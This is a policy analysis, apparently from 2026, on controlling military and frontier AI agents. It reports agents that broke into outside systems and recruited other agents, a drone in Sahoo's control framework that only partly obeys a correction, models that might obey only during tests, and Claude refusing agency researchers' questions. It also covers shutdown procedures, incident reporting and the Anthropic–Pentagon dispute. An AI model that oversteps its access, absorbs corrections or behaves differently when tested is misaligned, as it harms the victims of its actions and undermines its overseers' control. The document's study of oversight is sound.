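The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended and too late to stop it. An OpenAI agent gained access to the Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, and the Australian government received a report about it 84 days later, on 10 September.

The nine days are how long OpenAI took to find out what its own agents had done. The 84 days run until the victim's government heard about the breach, so they also include any time between discovery and notification. A legal reporting deadline could shorten the wait after discovery, but discovering a breach sooner requires better monitoring.

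A long delay is especially harmful if an agent's reach keeps growing. For example, an agent that takes over one new machine every hour would hold 216 after nine days, while one that starts with a single machine and doubles its total every day would hold 512. If the operators had noticed in half the time, the first would have held 108 and the second about 23. These numbers are invented, but the July agents did draw in other agents as they went.

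Nine days is far too long for a fault in targeting software to go undetected, even if the software does harm at a constant rate. At the rate of the first day against Iran, 1,000 targets in 24 hours, such a fault could affect 9,000 targets.

Faster alarms would not be enough without someone responsible for investigating odd behavior that hasn't yet done any damage. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using a message board almost two months before the security alert of 19 July.

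### Disconnecting a system that people rely on

Stopping a software agent means withdrawing its passwords and permissions, halting its copies and ending any programs it started. Someone has to be available at any hour to order this. Gillibrand's bill, in the text printed by the U.S. Senate, would require a clearly identified person or chain of people to be responsible for each high-consequence use and to have the "authority and practical ability to pause, override, deactivate, or terminate" it. "Practical ability" is a useful addition because an officer with the authority to order a shutdown might still need two hours to reach the technicians.

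A drone that has lost its communications link can't receive an order to stop. Designers can make it stop when it no longer receives permission to continue, but then an enemy can disable it by jamming the link. Commanders have to weigh that risk against the risk of a drone that nobody can recall, and they may reasonably choose differently for a drone that photographs a road than for one that attacks vehicles.

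Even when the link works, shutting a system down may be the wrong decision. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that a shutdown would prevent and *C* the harm that it would cause, shutting down makes sense when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. In the example above, 8% of alarms are real, so *H* must be more than 12.5 times *C*. Shutting down the spare-parts agent easily meets that test, because losing it for an afternoon would do almost no harm. Shutting down software that coordinates a ship's defenses during a missile attack might not, because doing so on a false alarm could sink the ship. For systems like that, more reliable alarms and partial restrictions are more useful than a faster switch.

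After disconnecting an agent, staff have to recover by finding out what it changed, restoring that from copies it couldn't reach, and replacing every password it may have seen. The work has to continue in the meantime, so Gillibrand's bill calls for "fallback procedures and mission-continuity measures," which can be hard to provide. By Just Security's account, the United States processed about ten times as many targets on the first day against Iran as it could have before Maven. A command that switched Maven off might therefore fall back to a tenth of its pace, or less if its staff were out of practice at doing the work by hand. Commanders will hesitate to turn off a system they depend on that heavily.

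### "The Controllability Trap"

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) treats human control over an AI agent as a matter of degree. It proposes that armed forces measure control continuously and reduce the agent's autonomy in steps as the measurements get worse. It identifies six ways control can fail and pairs each with a precaution, a measurement and a response.

| Failure | Precaution before or during use | What to measure | Response |
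|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence: the agent takes an order to mean something its operator did not intend | Compare its reading of sample orders with the intended meaning, including when an enemy supplies false context | Average agreement between intended and actual meaning | Stepwise restrictions |
| Correction absorption: the agent accepts a correction but hardly changes course | Test that corrections produce the intended change | Actual change in behavior divided by intended change | Stepwise restrictions |
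| Belief resistance: the agent trusts its own evidence over its operator | Track the source of each belief and require the agent to defer | Largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's | Reset the disputed beliefs and rebuild them from approved sources |
| Commitment irreversibility: small permitted steps add up to something nobody can undo | Give the agent a budget of irreversible actions | Share of the budget left | Pause until a commander authorizes more |
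| State divergence: the operator loses track of what the agent is doing | Require regular check-ins | Time since the last successful check-in | Reversible actions only until the next check-in |
| Cascade severance: one compromised agent sets off defensive reactions in the others | Have agents report odd behavior to people and not react to it themselves | Share of agents that respond and follow their last orders | Isolate the unresponsive agents and regroup the rest |

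The control quality score is the lowest of the six measurements, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Above 0.8 the mission continues as normal. Between 0.6 and 0.8 the commander checks more often. Below 0.6 the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.4 they hold position and need permission for every action. Below 0.2 they fall back on a safe behavior chosen in advance, such as returning to base.

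Sahoo wants software outside the agent to impose the restrictions, so that the agent can't reason its way around them. Between checks, the commander would also send small, harmless corrections that look like ordinary orders, to test whether the agent still obeys. Evaluation awareness could undermine this test, since a model that can tell tests from real work might obey only during tests.

Five groups share responsibility. Developers build the controls into the agent, and the offices that buy it set the passing scores and test the agent against them. Commanders set budgets and check-in times, watch the scores and order any resets. National regulators set standards, audit compliance, and conduct or oversee a review whenever the score drops below 0.6. International bodies develop norms and receive anonymized findings.

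### A correction that only half works

Sahoo illustrates the framework with eight surveillance drones that watch a contested river crossing and check in every 15 minutes. The score starts at 0.92. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data suggesting an important target nearby. Three drones accept the data, the gap between their beliefs and the commander's grows, and the score falls to 0.64. The commander schedules more check-ins and sends a test correction.

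Five minutes later the commander orders the drones to ignore the supposed target. Two of the three comply, but the third acknowledges the order and moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the area. This is correction absorption, which a log entry reading only "order acknowledged" would have hidden. The score drops to 0.58, and all eight drones lose permission to do anything irreversible. The commander then resets the third drone's belief state about the target and flags the false data source for the whole group. The score recovers to 0.71 at 33 minutes and 0.86 at 45.

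The example is well chosen because the commander keeps the mission going. But the drone's score fell below 0.6 because of the gap in beliefs, which stood at 0.58, not the disobedience. Sahoo divides the measured response to a correction, 0.4, by a target of 0.6, which gives 0.67. So if the drone had disregarded more than half of its order with no recorded difference in beliefs, its score would have stayed in the band where it keeps its freedom of action.

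The score is also too strict in one respect. Once an agent has used 40% of its irreversibility budget, any further use takes the overall score below 0.6 and freezes the budget. The agent could therefore never use the remaining 60% unless the commander added more. Better calibration could fix both problems, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measurements need calibrating against real systems.

The larger practical difficulty is how much attention this takes. If the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board had each checked in every 15 minutes, they would have produced 4,800 summaries an hour, and spending one minute on each would have kept 80 people reading continuously. Sahoo suggests letting AI handle routine monitoring, which saves labor but means that someone has to check the monitoring AI. Several of the measurements also rely on the agent to report its own beliefs and plans truthfully.

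An enemy could turn the safeguards against their owner, a tactic Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance." It might jam check-ins or plant odd data to lower the score until the drones restrict themselves, so that it doesn't have to shoot them down. Sahoo recommends keeping the exact thresholds secret, varying them at random within approved limits and including such attacks in pre-purchase tests.

The framework is a proposal, and its drone mission is invented and its scores illustrative. They show how the parts are meant to fit together, but not that the framework would work on a real system. It does give legislators something more specific to ask for than "human control." For example, they could require that a missed check-in limit an agent to reversible actions, which an inspector could verify.

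### Reports to someone outside the unit

A unit whose AI agent has misbehaved may prefer to deal with it quietly, and secrecy makes that easier. The incident program in the House defense bill is meant to change this. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* (2026), an analysis on the law firm Wiley's website, describes it as the first program of its kind. The program would collect, track and analyze reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon, make sure they are fixed, and protect people who report them. The June proposal left most other details vague.

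Gillibrand's bill is more precise. It would require contracts with suppliers of frontier models to include a reporting clause. A supplier would have 72 hours from discovery to report stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), foreign espionage, a compromised supply chain or tampering with training data. It would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and "materially concerning model behavior," which includes deception, evasion of safeguards and "unauthorized autonomous action." The defense secretary would have to notify the armed services committees within seven days of receiving a supplier's report or of the Pentagon discovering an incident itself.

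These deadlines would not have required quick notice of the July attack. If they had run from when OpenAI traced the attack, on 20 July, the company could have waited until 27 July to tell the Pentagon, and the secretary until 3 August to tell Congress, 23 days after the attack began. A model that breaks into another company might fall under the slower rule, even though one that tries to copy its own weights would fall under the 72-hour rule. Each deadline runs from discovery, so a supplier that monitors its agents badly would have longer to report.

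In October, Gillibrand and the Indiana Republican Jim Banks proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, a bill aimed at large suppliers. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, it covers companies whose AI deals with the Pentagon are worth at least $100 million, among other conditions. The Pentagon agreed to contracts of up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies in 2025, so the threshold could be low enough to include the main suppliers.

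Under this bill, the defense secretary would have 180 days to issue regulations requiring these companies to disclose their security practices, who has access to their model weights, and any past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. At least every 90 days, the companies would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete. They would also have to report events such as the theft of weights within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behavior within seven days, after finding that the problem is material. These deadlines resemble those in Gillibrand's earlier bill.

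The bill's security guidance, by contrast, is voluntary. It might resemble a June House amendment under which the secretary would give AI contractors nonbinding advice on reducing espionage, insider threats and other risks from their own staff (U.S. House, 2026). Banks has stressed the danger of spies, and Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* mentions his concern about Chinese nationals working at these labs. This concern may help win Republican votes for the bill, including its provisions on autonomous behavior.

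The Wiley analysis, *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, suggests that contractors may hesitate to show the government unfinished models if they must report every vulnerability. That is plausible, and it would be a loss because early access gives military testers more time. A narrower reporting duty could cover only unsanctioned actions outside the test environment, which companies have less excuse for withholding.

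A reportable incident is also hard to define. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different framework, points to the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

### The FRONTIER Act

The Pentagon's suppliers train and test their models long before a military user sees them, and the July break-in happened at that stage. The main House bill on developers is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July. By September it had only been referred to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent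 audits of AI models*.

The bill would require developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. The larger of these developers would also have to publish a safety plan and undergo an annual audit, and the very largest would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess them continuously. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

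The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is harmed. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary by a writer who is not a lawyer, reads this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. That reading seems natural, but the bill's definitions do not explain the term, and companies could argue that a brief escape doesn't qualify. California's definition, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the July attack would not have met it.

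The FRONTIER Act lists nine subjects for a developer's safety plan, including protecting model weights and responding to incidents, but not keeping a model inside its test environment. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, called for containment language in response to the Hugging Face attack. He also wanted a committee to take up the bill in September, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

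*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan was rewriting the bill by November. The new version would require more incident reporting. Developers would also have to disclose any recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) and open it to audits. The bill would override state laws only where they are less strict. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

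These audits would address recursive self-improvement, the form of runaway AI furthest from today's military systems. Gillibrand's bill also covers it, but only by requiring suppliers to report a model's automated research toward more powerful AI. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there is no agreed method for evaluating either recursive self-improvement or loss of control. Still, auditors could begin by checking simpler facts, such as which changes to a model no person had reviewed.

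The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a whole model's development or use if it posed an imminent risk of a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with a chance of renewal. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who considers this power among the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. A rival draft from Anthropic would make the Commerce Department ask a federal judge for such an order, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Bullock calls Anthropic's draft weaker overall.

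Little in the July text would bind the government's own projects. It defines a developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce," which covers OpenAI but probably not a Pentagon laboratory that trains a model for its own use. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government." The emergency orders depend on that definition, so the commerce secretary probably could not use them against a lawful military operation.

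A commercial model on a Pentagon network is a less clear case. The supplier is still a developer, and the clause on loss of control does not include the exclusion for lawful government activity, so the supplier might have to report an escape there. But the Pentagon may not tell the supplier what happens on a classified system. If the Pentagon trained the model itself, only rules written for the Pentagon, such as the seven-day requirement in Gillibrand's bill, would require it to notify Congress.

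## Who sets the limits when the military buys AI

A supplier may want a say in how the military uses its model on a classified network, even if it can't see what happens there. In early 2026, Anthropic insisted on having a say in how its Claude models were used, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. The dispute shows how far a company can restrain the armed forces, although it was mostly about what people might do with Claude and only partly about what Claude might do on its own.

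### Contracts, refusals and monitoring

A contract can forbid a use and let the company stop supplying a customer who breaks the terms. The terms still apply on a classified network, but the company may never learn of a violation. If an analyst used the model to compile files on American protesters, probably nobody would tell the company. Ending the contract is also drastic, because it takes the model away from every unit that followed the terms.

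A company can also train its model to refuse certain tasks. These refusals are part of the model, so they still work on an isolated network with no connection to the company. Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* argues that such safeguards are not filters attached to a finished product, and that removing them produces a different system with unpredictable behavior. That probably overstates how fixed they are. Anthropic itself made a version with fewer restrictions, Claude Gov, for national security customers, and anyone who holds a model's weights can weaken its refusals with more training.

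Refusals also depend on how much information the model has about its task. A model matching a million phone locations with home addresses may not have information showing whether the phones belong to Americans or to foreign soldiers.

Companies can also monitor use. They run classifiers that scan requests and answers, and their staff investigate whatever the classifiers flag. The company sees this traffic on an ordinary cloud service, but on a classified network it sees only what the Pentagon allows. To monitor use there, it needs both classifiers running inside the network and staff with security clearances.

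### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic built limits into both its contract terms and Claude itself, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). The dispute began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to bring Claude to GenAI.mil. It asked Anthropic to replace its ban on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans with permission for "all lawful uses," according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026). Under such any-lawful-use terms, the supplier sets no limits beyond the law.

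In January Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put that language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him three days to accept it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to lawful-use terms. KIOS's *Hegseth threatens to blacklist Anthropic over 'woke AI' concerns* (2026) reported that officials threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law that can compel companies to produce goods for national security.

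Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a separate reason for each of the two uses:

- **Mass domestic surveillance** can be legal because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, for millions of people at once.
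- **Fully autonomous weapons** may one day be critical to national defense, but today's frontier models are not reliable enough to power them. Amodei offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, and by his account it did not accept.

Congress could address the objection to surveillance by restricting what the government may buy. The objection to weapons would weaken as AI models improved, though Amodei also wanted proper oversight of the weapons.

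Amodei wrote that the two exceptions had not, to his knowledge, held up the military's use of Claude. Pentagon officials said Anthropic first presented 25 pages of restrictions and took several contentious months to reduce them to two, according to a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Both accounts could be true, since a customer may resent a long negotiation even if the resulting limits would hardly affect its work.

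### Two designations and two courts

On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. The label lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage, and had normally been used for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Hegseth also barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. He made a formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

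The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: exclusion upheld, 2–1 |
| Does the government have to show a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
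| Latest known position | Still in effect in late September | Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending in late November |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on four of five claims. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim." Lin found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticizing the government, and that it had given the company no chance to respond. She also found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

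The Washington court considered the narrower question of whether the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to see a risk, and two of its three judges thought it did. The government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential Pentagon operation would violate its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The Pentagon argued that people might die if the model refused during a battle.

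Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the Pentagon considered authorized. He accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

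Both rulings can stand because they interpret different laws. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but the appeals ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

### The order to contractors

While the courts deliberated, the Pentagon had trouble carrying out its ban. In mid-July the Air Force told many large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from all software for weapons and control systems by 1 September, or risk losing their business with the Pentagon. Within a month it told them to "stand by" and that they did not have to remove anything for now. A Pentagon official described the new guidance as temporary and the ban as absolute.

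By then officials said that almost all the classified systems that had used Claude had switched to other models, and that Maven no longer used Anthropic's tools, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But the Pentagon's National Security Agency (NSA) was still using Anthropic's Mythos model on an "experimental" basis to test the military's own networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A recently departed official told the newspaper that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament." This exception is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic's products are too risky for the Pentagon, unless the risk depends mainly on what the Pentagon uses them for.

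On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The prediction is based on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive.

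There is no sign of a settlement. On 20 November Under Secretary Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that its terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader ban than the one in Amodei's statement, which covers two uses. Michael may have been describing the earlier, longer list, or reading the limit on autonomous weapons very broadly.

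### What OpenAI agreed to

On 27 February, the day Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic ran out, OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit." OpenAI argues that its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's had. But the contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes," so the exact wording of its exceptions matters.

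OpenAI published some of that wording. The contract bars the model from directing autonomous weapons on its own if "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each strike, this clause might allow the model to direct weapons that the Pentagon has approved under its own policy.

OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes cannot loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. A sentence about testing dates the directive 25 January 2023, but the clause on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. The missing date could matter soon, since the president has ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

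The surveillance terms are tighter. On 2 March the two sides added language that bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources, a loophole Amodei had complained about four days earlier. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. But the ban covers only intentional surveillance, so an analyst who collected Americans' data while looking for foreigners could argue that it was an accident.

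OpenAI relies more on technology than on these clauses. It keeps the models in the cloud, runs its own safeguards and classifiers, and assigns security-cleared engineers and safety researchers to the work. It says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. That is an advantage over a contract alone, although a classifier can check the request and the answer but not what an officer later does with the answer.

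OpenAI also argues that a cloud model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need a model on board. This is true of a drone that has lost its link, but a drone with a working link could take orders from a model in a data center. Keeping the model in the cloud therefore makes fully autonomous weapons harder to build but does not rule them out.

The September ruling also creates a difficulty for OpenAI. Katsas saw a risk in a supplier's ability to change its model to block tasks the Pentagon considers authorized, and OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has accepted lawful-use terms and has no open contract dispute. But if its classifiers blocked an operation the Pentagon considered lawful, the Pentagon could make much the same argument against OpenAI.

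### Who should decide

Hegseth compared Anthropic with Raytheon, which doesn't tell the military how to use the missiles it makes. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that control belongs to the commander in chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company," as MeriTalk reported. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. But it objects, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, to a company that becomes part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations."

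This is a strong argument about democracy, because nobody elected Amodei, and a future head of Anthropic could choose worse limits or drop the current ones. The comparison with Raytheon works less well for autonomous weapons, because a missile maker tells its customers the conditions in which its missiles are reliable. Castro (2026) points out in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* that contractors in aerospace and other high-risk fields routinely impose testing requirements and operational limits.

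The Pentagon's argument also depends on someone outside the Pentagon deciding what is lawful. The Constitution and Congress set much of the law on surveillance. But the main rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite, so a contract that allows any lawful use largely lets the Pentagon set its own limits.

Castro wants Congress to set the rules, because companies will treat guardrails as negotiable if the government can use contracts to pressure them into removing them. Raul (2026), in *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*, also calls for legislation, though he signed a brief supporting Anthropic and so is not neutral. OpenAI says it backs legislation on the highest-risk military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Senator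 Slotkin's bill would write versions of both of Anthropic's limits into law, which would give suppliers less reason to insist on their own.

Lawmakers have also tried to protect suppliers that refuse contract terms. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment against this kind of retaliation, but it failed. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of the July hearing in San Francisco, mentions a later attempt in a defense bill for next year. Language in that bill would stop the government from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. If that language changes only the law at issue in San Francisco, the Pentagon could still use the 2018 act, under which it won in Washington.

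### A banned use and a runaway agent

Neither of Anthropic's limits would have stopped the hypothetical agent that opens a forbidden database to reconcile spare-parts records. All of these contracts permit managing spare parts, and lists of banned uses don't cover how an agent does a permitted job. Anthropic's own models showed the same problem when they broke into three organizations during tests, in the same year that the company held out for stricter terms.

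The ban on fully autonomous weapons is somewhat relevant to runaway AI. It would keep an unreliable model out of a job where a single mistake can kill people, though it would not make the model more reliable.

In May, appeals court judges in Washington raised a concern related to runaway AI. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," Katsas said, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Their concern applies to every frontier model, including those that replaced Claude. The Pentagon said it worried that Claude would refuse to do what officers asked, which is nearly the opposite of a runaway agent.

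A supplier's monitoring has more to offer against runaway AI than its list of banned uses. Suppose a model exceeds its authority in one task out of 10,000. A unit that gives it 200 tasks a week would wait almost a year, on average, for the first failure. A supplier that monitors 5 million tasks a week for all its customers would have about 500 failures to study in the first week, and could correct the model before most units had seen one. (The numbers are invented, and they assume the supplier notices the failures.)

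In July, OpenAI took nine days to trace an attack to agents on its own systems, which is a reason not to expect too much of suppliers. A model may also fail in military work in ways it does not in civilian work, especially if the military version refuses fewer requests. A supplier can correct a model on an isolated network only when someone there installs the update.

The Pentagon fears a supplier's ability to correct a model remotely, because the supplier could use the same access to restrict it. The two sides could divide control so that, for example, the supplier's cleared staff see the alarms and propose changes, while the Pentagon tests each change and decides whether to install it. A contract could also require the supplier to report when its model fails elsewhere, as some of the bills in Congress would. OpenAI's published terms do not mention agents that exceed their authority, although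 its safeguards might catch some of them.

### If the government owns the system

The Pentagon could avoid a supplier's limits by running AI itself. The administration has asked Congress for $46 billion to fund government-owned AI infrastructure as part of a $350 billion reconciliation package. Pentagon officials argue that reconciliation gives them more flexibility for large one-time investments, while House appropriators called the funding strategy "risky and uncoordinated," according to MeriTalk. Republicans lose their majorities on 3 January, so they would have to pass any party-line package before then.

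Owning the computers is different from owning the model, and the supplier's limits would survive in one case but not the other.

| Limit | Supplier hosts its model | Pentagon hosts a supplier's model | Pentagon trains its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms on use | Apply | Apply, but the supplier may not see violations | None |
| Trained refusals | Supplier decides | Come with the model, unless the Pentagon may retrain it | Pentagon decides |
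| Supplier's monitoring | Possible, with cleared staff on classified systems | Only if the Pentagon allows it | None |
| Proposed laws for AI developers | Would apply to the supplier | Would apply to the supplier | Probably would not apply |
| The Pentagon's own rules | Apply | Apply | Apply |

Government ownership of the model would have some safety advantages. The Pentagon could inspect the training data, keep complete logs and change the model without asking a company. No supplier could switch it off during a war or alter it in secret. Responsibility would also be clearer, because the Pentagon would have trained the model itself and could not blame a contractor for it.

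But without an outside supplier, the Pentagon would lose the experience a supplier gains from other customers, and no outside company would be in a position to object. Most of the duties in the FRONTIER Act fall on commercial developers, reporting clauses in supply contracts apply only if there is a supplier, and the voluntary White House accord covers only the companies that signed it. If the Pentagon used agents to help train their successors, it would also bring research on self-improving AI into a classified laboratory that outside auditors would have no automatic right to enter.

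Congress could apply the same duties to the Pentagon's own models, with reports going to the armed services committees. But with no outside supplier, the people who discovered an incident would usually work for the department that caused it.

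## What oversight bodies can see, demand and stop

An oversight body is an institution with a formal duty to examine military AI, such as a committee of Congress, an auditor, an inspector general or an office within the Pentagon. Its usefulness against runaway AI depends on whether it can see the system, understand it, compel answers about it, and halt it in time. The unit that runs an AI agent may be able to do all of this within an hour, but it would also have to admit that something had gone wrong. Oversight bodies are more independent but know less about the agent.

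### Congress

Members of Congress can see classified information by virtue of their office, but their aides need a security clearance. For the most sensitive programs, the defense secretary can limit the details to the chairs and senior minority members of the defense committees. Perhaps a dozen legislators would know about an AI system in such a program, and few of them could discuss it with a technical adviser. Even in an ordinary classified briefing, members hear what officials have prepared and do not read an AI agent's logs.

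Secrecy can also split an inquiry between committees. In late November, House Republicans removed the Intelligence Committee from a closed session with Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, and said the committee would hold a separate classified session. A Democratic spokesperson replied that the committee's chairman had not formally requested one, according to International Business Times Australia's *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026). That inquiry is about chip exports, but if a military AI agent crossed from a supply system into an intelligence database, several committees could claim the case and none might hear all of it.

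Normally only the majority party in Congress can compel answers, so this fall Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two House committees, could only ask the White House for a briefing by 11 November on the president's use of chatbots and any past incidents. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that their letter cited a strike on an Iranian school, although nobody has publicly shown that AI caused it. They also cited a near miss in which the military prepared to intercept a ship it had misidentified.

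Democrats gain subpoena power on 3 January, but a subpoena can take a long time to produce an answer. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021. In *Pentagon Oversight* (2026), its advice to defense companies, the law firm Crowell & Moring predicts that the Pentagon will resist again and that investigators will soon turn to contractors for records and testimony. That would work better for questions about how a company won a contract than for questions about an agent on a classified network, because the agent's supplier may have no logs to hand over.

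Congress can also require reports, and on autonomous weapons it already does. Basumallik and colleagues list three duties from recent defense acts:

- The Pentagon must brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09.
- It must send them a written notice within 30 days of waiving the directive, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex.
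- It must report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

Some members of Congress may therefore know whether the Pentagon has finished rewriting the directive, as Trump ordered, even though no public version has appeared. But the Pentagon doesn't have to tell Congress when it extends a waiver past the expected date, and none of the three reporting duties covers an office AI agent that opens a forbidden database.

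Congress does not necessarily learn more by requiring more reports. Fortune (2026), citing GAO, reported that the number it requires from the Pentagon rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. Under Secretary Michael said that AI can draft a report in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. That saves time on routine reports, but staff presumably spent some of those 200 hours checking whether the contents were true, and a report on an AI incident would still need that checking.

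### Power over money

Congress could forbid the Pentagon to spend money on an AI system that lacked, for example, a tested shutdown procedure. The president could veto a bill with that condition, and Democrats will not have the votes to override him, as Boudreaux points out in *Democrats to challenge Pentagon's $1.5T budget request, aim for under $1T*. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

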